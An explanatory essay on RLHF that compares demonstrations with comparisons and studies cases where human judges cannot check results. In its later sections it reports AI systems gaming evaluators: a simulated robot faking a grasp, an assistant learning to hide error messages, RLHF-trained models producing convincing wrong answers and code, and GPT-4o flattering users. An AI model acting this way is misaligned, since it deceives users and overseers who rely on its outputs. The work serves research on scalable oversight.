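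At each step, the model received the question and part of a web page as text. It responded with a command, for example to search, follow a link, scroll or save a quotation. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer of about a paragraph, citing the quotations it had saved.

A pretrained model couldn't use the browser because it hadn't learned the commands, so contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations using a version designed for people. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models. The researchers trained reward models on about 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

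Their best system used a model trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The model generated 64 answers to each question, and the system returned the one the reward model scored highest. People compared the system's answers with several alternatives.

| Comparison | Share of preferences won |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 against the demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Best of 64 against the most popular Reddit answers | 69% |
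| Best of 64 against a single answer from the imitation-trained model | 68% |
| Reinforcement learning against the imitation-trained model | 58% |

The 56% is better evidence than the wins over Reddit users' summaries, because the researchers paid these demonstrators and gave them instructions that closely matched the criteria for the comparisons. The model's answers and the demonstrators' answers also had similar style and references, so the judges couldn't easily tell them apart.

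The table doesn't compare the imitation-trained model with the demonstrators. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds across these tests, a single answer from that model would have beaten the demonstrators' answers about 37% of the time. Selection by the reward model would then explain the change from worse than the demonstrators to slightly better. Nakano and colleagues likewise conclude that human feedback was essential, since nobody would expect a model to exceed 50% by imitation alone. They add that an imitator might still do so by being more consistent than the people it copied, which is how the small chess models outplayed their teachers.

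The margin is modest, however. The model got 64 attempts at each question, which let it visit many more websites than one person would and use the most promising results. On factual accuracy alone, it did only about as well as the demonstrators. The contractors were competent users of a search engine rather than experts on the questions.

Reinforcement learning gave a smaller improvement than choosing among 64 answers, and combining the two was hardly better than choosing alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons. The reward model had learned mostly from answers by imitation-trained models, with and without selection, so reinforcement learning may have exploited the reward model's errors more easily. Reinforcement learning also made the model's attempts less varied, so selection had less to choose from.

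They also warn that the result depends on how well researchers prepare the imitation-trained model. They carefully chose its temperature and training length, which alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning. A study that tunes the imitation-trained model less carefully will make comparisons look more valuable than they are.

More demonstrations would have helped, but slowly. Each doubling of their number raised the imitation-trained model's score by about 0.13 points on the reward scale, equivalent to winning 53% of the time against the earlier version. Selecting the best of 64 answers raised the score by about 0.75 points. If the trend continued, matching that gain with demonstrations alone would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations. This is a large extrapolation, but it suggests why the researchers paid for comparisons.

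Nakano and colleagues required references to make judging easier. A labeller can check whether a quotation supports a claim much faster than she can research the claim. But this also rewards a model for choosing quotations that convince labellers, even when those quotations misrepresent the evidence. When asked a TruthfulQA question about whether a wish made about a dream would come true, the model answered that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought, and it based this answer on an unreliable website.

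### How far a few demonstrations can go

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of training a family of chatbots, makes a general case for comparisons. It argues that labellers vary widely in how well they write. A model that imitates them learns from their poor answers as well as their good ones, and it can't write better than the best of them. Labellers differ less when they compare two answers, and they can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written.

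Karpathy makes the same argument with his example of the paperclip poem, but the Meta researchers had paid for both kinds of data. The WebGPT result also fits this explanation of why training worked, though the Meta researchers didn't isolate it in an experiment with equal budgets.

Another 2023 study, *LIMA*, suggested that developers might need very little human data of any kind. Its researchers, several of them also at Meta, fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. People judged the model's answers to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

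*LIMA* concludes that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what style to answer in. If this is right, a few good examples of that style should be enough. The InstructGPT study offers some support, since 13,000 relevant demonstrations helped the model more than a million academic ones.

These percentages are less favourable to imitation than they seem, because they include ties. People preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. The models also differed in their pretraining, so beating DaVinci003 doesn't show that 1,000 demonstrations work better than human feedback. To test that, researchers would have to train the same pretrained model both ways.

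Later work also found that additional demonstrations keep helping. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite the earlier *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which found that performance rose with the number of demonstrations according to a power law. This means each further improvement needs much more data than the one before, so a thousand examples can bring a large share of the benefit but not all of it.

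The dispute is partly about different goals. *LIMA* is evidence that a small number of examples can bring out much of what a pretrained model can already do. A developer may instead want answers better than those in the examples, and a test against other chatbots doesn't measure whether the model produces them.

### Demonstrations and comparisons on the same budget

The summarisation and InstructGPT studies both trained their RLHF models on additional human data, so neither could show how a developer should divide a fixed budget. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this question with more than 1,000 training runs. They started from openly available pretrained models, mainly two with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them on up to 20,000 examples per task.

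For each budget, they tried five ways of dividing the examples, ranging from all demonstrations to all comparisons. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems. The models learned from comparisons using DPO.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, models generally did better when a larger share were comparisons. On three of the four tasks, models trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as models trained on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. A developer who chose a poor mix could therefore need four times as many examples for the same result.

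Training without demonstrations gave worse results, especially in maths. The pretrained model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for a solution in steps. Training it on 10,000 comparisons produced some reasoning but barely improved its answers. When a tenth or less of the budget was spent on demonstrations first, scores on tests like this rose by 15 to 20%.

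DPO penalises a policy for moving away from its reference model, so it struggles to teach a style that the reference model rarely uses. Training on a few demonstrations moves the reference model itself towards that style. When the researchers trained without demonstrations, weakening the penalty also helped slightly, as expected if this explanation is right.

These experiments assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues then looked up earlier studies, which had put a human demonstration at $0.50 to $1.00 and a human comparison at about $0.67. When they repeated the analysis with other price ratios, demonstrations were worth more of the budget only if the budget was small or if they were much cheaper than comparisons.

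Those prices are for fairly simple work. A demonstration by a doctor or an experienced programmer costs far more, which strengthens the case for comparisons if cheaper labellers can judge the answers. When the judge must also be a doctor, much of the saving disappears.

However, the results don't isolate the value of human judgement. Each comparison includes two complete answers, and when better models wrote them, the trained model learns partly by imitating the preferred one. For instance, the summarisation data came from the 2020 study, so models that had already learned the task wrote many of the summaries. A developer who has to produce the answers as well as judge them might face different costs.

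Only the summarisation and helpfulness tasks used human data. For maths, GPT-4o produced both the demonstrations and the comparisons. It also judged the models' summaries and their answers on the helpfulness task. Even with the best division of the budget, adding comparisons improved maths performance only modestly over demonstrations alone. Comparisons helped more on a task with many possible good answers, such as summarising.

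Demonstrations can also improve the reward model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method called AIHF that learns a reward from demonstrations and comparisons together. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, its reward model averaged 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons. The gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. On difficult conversations, the score fell slightly, from 56.6% to 55.4%. AIHF used additional data, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that demonstrations contain information about quality that the comparisons lacked.

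### Human comparisons in recent models

Raghavendra and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers usually train on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards, and that this process produced many of the leading models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for shaping a language model after pretraining, and says that it begins with workers ranking a model's outputs.

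Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the work people still do. Bowman noted in 2023 that developers generally no longer disclosed how they trained their newest models. InstructGPT is still unusual because its developers published the number of prompts at each stage, the instructions to labellers and the results of a survey asking whether the labellers enjoyed the work.

DeepSeek's account of R1 gives one example of how newer training uses preferences. In the last stage, the developers used verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and logic. General requests have no such check, so for these they used reward models meant to capture human preferences. They thus still relied on comparisons to judge open-ended writing and advice, which InstructGPT's labellers had mostly judged. But developers can also train a reward model on comparisons made by another AI model, so using one doesn't show how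 many people they still pay to judge responses.

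## When people cannot reliably judge the result

In one of the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) concludes that the method is only as good as people's intuition about which behaviour looks correct.

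The people comparing the clips could hardly have noticed the trick, because a flat picture gives little sign of how far the hand is from the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They could do this because they had spotted the trick and knew what information was missing.

RLHF favours outputs that look good to people, even when other outputs are better. This problem is separate from overoptimisation because it would remain even if the reward model predicted people's choices perfectly.

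### Judges who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF teaches when the judge sees only part of what happened. She guesses the rest and prefers whichever output she expects to be better. If J is a policy's true average quality and J_obs is its average quality in her estimation, then

J_obs = J + overestimation − underestimation

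where the last two terms are the average amounts by which she overrates and underrates its work. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds a policy with the highest possible J_obs. Suppose this policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. According to the formula, the judge must then overrate it more than the best policy, underrate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first outcome *deceptive inflation*. The second is *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real quality to show the judge how well it is doing. They compare this to a PhD student who spends her entire weekly meeting showing how hard she has worked, which leaves no time to plan next steps. Their mathematical proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge, and it also applies to DPO.

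Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The user judges its work from a log. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a failure she can see is worth −5 to her, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt at all 0. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log hides a failure, she values it at −0.6. She therefore prefers it to an honest error message, and her comparisons teach the assistant to hide errors, even if it has no plan to deceive her. She would prefer the error message only if she thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

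If developers know exactly what the judge believes about the parts she can't see, they can sometimes correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the correction found the best policy in three. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons could show how much the user minded that. The judge in these tests was a program with known beliefs, whereas developers have to guess the beliefs of human labellers, whose beliefs may differ.

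### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes real people worse at spotting mistakes. The study used two tasks with known answers to measure how often people were wrong.

In the first task, a model read a question about a long text, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes, with access to the text, to decide which answer was right. The texts average about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. In both tasks, the researchers paid the evaluators more for correct decisions.

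For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained models with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest official tests.

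| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

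People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators' error rate after RLHF was higher than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

When checking programs, the evaluators put at least as much effort into the trained model's work, spending slightly longer on it and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and they often passed every test the evaluators wrote. For one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Yet the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests, while the untrained model's program failed the first one.

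Both models made up evidence when answering the questions, but the trained model's was more convincing. The untrained model sometimes started out arguing for one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which evaluators easily noticed. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining mistakes misled people much less often.

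Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that neither reward model for the question-answering task received the text the questions were about, so the models couldn't check answers and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy received a version of the text cut to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o classified nearly nine in ten of these shortened texts as not containing enough information to determine the answer.

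Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, giving the full text to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer language model that could read longer inputs, which they also asked to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they shortened the texts again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or ask people to judge their model's answers.

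Wen and colleagues said that the missing information was part of the design, because people with little time can't check a long text either. That describes many labelling jobs reasonably well, but it doesn't explain why the policy should lack the information too. A model that can't work out the answer can increase its reward only by being more persuasive. The rerun suggests that a model with the full text can persuade more easily by giving the right answer.

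The results for programs are harder to dismiss because the evaluators could run the code and only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. However, just ten students took part, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial products, though the feedback came from users rather than paid labellers.

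In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

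The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and didn't report how much each change had contributed.

If a user asks whether to quit her job and gives the reply a thumbs-up straight away, she is rewarding how the advice felt, because she hasn't yet seen how it turns out.

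OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up data as the new reward, so it was likely to miss the same fault.

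People could recognise the problem, since the testers had sensed it beforehand and OpenAI's staff identified it within two days of the full release. Users were judging one pleasant reply at a time, whereas the testers were considering how the model behaved overall. OpenAI has since said it will test for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users' ratings are good.

### Splitting the task into parts

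A more ambitious way to help judges is to give them smaller questions. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels without requiring labellers to read them. The method has three steps:

1. A program cuts the book into short sections, and the model summarises each one.
2. The program joins a group of these summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarises the combined text.
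3. The model keeps summarising its summaries until only one is left.

Before each section, the model also receives its summaries of earlier sections, which identify the characters. Labellers wrote demonstrations and compared outputs at every level. They judged the lowest-level summaries against passages from the book, and higher-level summaries against the summaries they were based on. Wu and colleagues estimate that each demonstration or comparison would have cost more than 50 times as much if the labeller had needed to read the book first.

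The model could summarise books of hundreds of thousands of words, but its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. They usually included important events, but often left out important details or missed the broader meaning.

For example, the best human summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* follows him from school in Hawaii to the presidency. The RLHF model's best summary starts with his election in 2008 and lists events from his time in office. A model trained only on demonstrations did worse. Its best summary introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is.

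The method still relies on people to judge each part, and on those judgements adding up to a judgement of the whole. If each of three rounds of summarising keeps an important detail 80% of the time, the detail survives all three only about half the time (0.8³). For example, the first summary of a detective novel may leave out an open window because it seems unimportant in chapter two, and the labeller who compares summaries of the whole plot then won't know about the window.

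Mistakes in low-level summaries can also pass into higher ones. If the model names the wrong murderer in one of these, labellers at higher levels will reward it for repeating the name. Wu and colleagues point out that anyone with the lower summaries can trace a claim back to the original text. But readers first have to suspect that the claim is wrong, and they can't trace a detail that was left out.

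Some tasks may not split into parts that people can judge separately. For example, every clause of a contract can be well written while two of them contradict each other. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how far this approach extends to natural tasks. Book summarisation suits it well because the parts are similar to one another and a simple program can do the splitting.

### Criticism written by models

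Splitting a task gives people less to read, but they still have to find the flaws themselves. Another approach is to have a model point them out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries and showed its comments to labellers.

With this help, labellers found more flaws without taking much more time. Most of the criticisms they submitted were based on one the model had written, and they edited only 15.3% of those. The number of serious flaws they reported rose, but the number of minor flaws rose the most. The model was better at helping them notice missing information than inaccuracies. Labellers who had help gave the summaries lower ratings.

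These figures don't prove that finding more flaws made people better judges, although it should. A labeller may leave a criticism unedited because she has checked it or because it sounds plausible. The lower ratings could be more accurate or merely harsher. The model learned to write criticisms from the same group of labellers, so its criticisms may have reminded them of standards they already had rather than helped them see new kinds of flaw.

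OpenAI later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid people to insert bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers therefore knew what a good criticism of each program should mention. They then trained the critic with RLHF.

People preferred the models' criticisms to those written by human reviewers 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. The models also found more bugs than the reviewers did. They found hundreds of errors in answers from ChatGPT's training data that people had rated as flawless, so labellers had been approving mistakes that could be found.

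The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with a critic, and decided which of its criticisms were correct, found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

How much a critic's false alarms matter depends on how common real bugs are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious bug, and that a critic finds 90% of these but also wrongly reports a bug in 20% of the sound programs. It will produce 90 true alarms and 180 false ones. A labeller who believes every alarm will reject twice as many sound programs as faulty ones, while one who tires of false alarms and ignores the critic will be judging without help.

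Training the critic on human judgements also brings back the original problem in a milder form. If labellers can't tell a real bug from an invented one, the critic can earn reward by inventing convincing bugs. But labellers can often test a specific claim. If the critic says a program crashes when a list is empty, for instance, they can run it with an empty list.

In a debate, a second model can answer such criticisms, which gives the judge another chance to notice false ones.

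### Judging against written criteria

Developers can also have a model judge outputs using a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as whether a story has a clear plot. People write the rubric once, and the model can then apply it to any number of outputs.

Training against a fixed rubric tends to stop working fairly soon. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to write short stories that another model scored against a rubric. The scores kept rising, but after a few hundred steps the stories stopped improving. Some became repetitive, and a few contained stray words from other languages.

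Motwani and colleagues then tried introducing the criteria one at a time. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories, and a copy of the model from before training picks the better story in every pair on a given criterion. A story that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7. The training procedure adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, while the older criteria share the rest. With three criteria, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

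They chose 100 steps because training on one criterion alone improved the stories' overall quality for only about that long. After that, overall quality declined even as the stories kept getting better on that criterion. Adding a new criterion at that point changes the goal before the model can exploit the old one for long.

With this method, models kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. The trained version of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat the original 54.6% of the time. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figure was 75.2%. Each model acted as its own judge during training, so we would expect this rise if larger models are better judges. But size can't be the only factor, because a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family reached 76.4%.

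A separate language model, GPT-5.2, judged most of the team's story-writing tests. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories 69.3% of the time, while DeepSeek V3.2 chose them 65.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 59.2%. When Claude scored stories individually against a rubric, it gave the trained model a slightly lower average than the original.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories by the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models, and chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of pairs. They would have agreed on only about 38% if each had chosen the trained model's story 70.5% of the time regardless of the stories' content, so they were evidently responding to the same qualities. But this test covered only one model, so it can't confirm that the method works better with larger ones.

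Motwani and colleagues say their method needs no human feedback, which is true of the comparisons made during training. However, people still decide what counts as a good story, because the researchers wrote the criteria by hand. If the criteria leave out originality, a model can score well with stories that resemble thousands of others. The original models had also already been trained to follow instructions.

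The rubric also can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks. The researchers applied their method to health advice, using 13 general criteria based on an existing benchmark. The trained model's score on that benchmark rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed rubric. One sample criterion is whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment it suggests. A judge without knowledge of a side effect can't detect its omission, and training won't teach the model to mention it. The model started as a copy of its judge, so it probably has the same gaps.

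### Testing judges on known answers

To test whether help makes people better judges, researchers need questions that the researchers can answer but the judges can't. Wen and colleagues gave judges too little time to read a text, then asked them questions about it that other people had answered without a time limit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions from the same collection and found that people who couldn't read the text chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate between two models, compared with 60% without one.

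OpenAI researchers introduced weak-to-strong experiments in 2023. In these experiments, a weaker model takes the place of the human judge and labels the examples used to train a stronger model. The stronger model often becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from.

Such experiments are useful only if the mistakes in them resemble the ones that matter. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on helping evaluators had not tested whether the help worked on subtle, misleading errors. They also tested a detector that looks for signs of wrongdoing in a model's internal calculations. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than chance on programs from the RLHF-trained model. CriticGPT is more encouraging because it learned from bugs that people had planted but also found bugs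 that nobody had planted.

Lang and colleagues mention another option, which is to combine many judgements made with partial information with a few made with full information. For book summaries, a full judgement costs about 50 times as much as a partial one, so having someone read the whole book for one judgement in every 50 would roughly double the cost of labelling. Comparing the full judgements with the partial ones would show how often the partial ones were wrong, and in what way. This works as long as someone, given enough time, can find out whether the answer is good.
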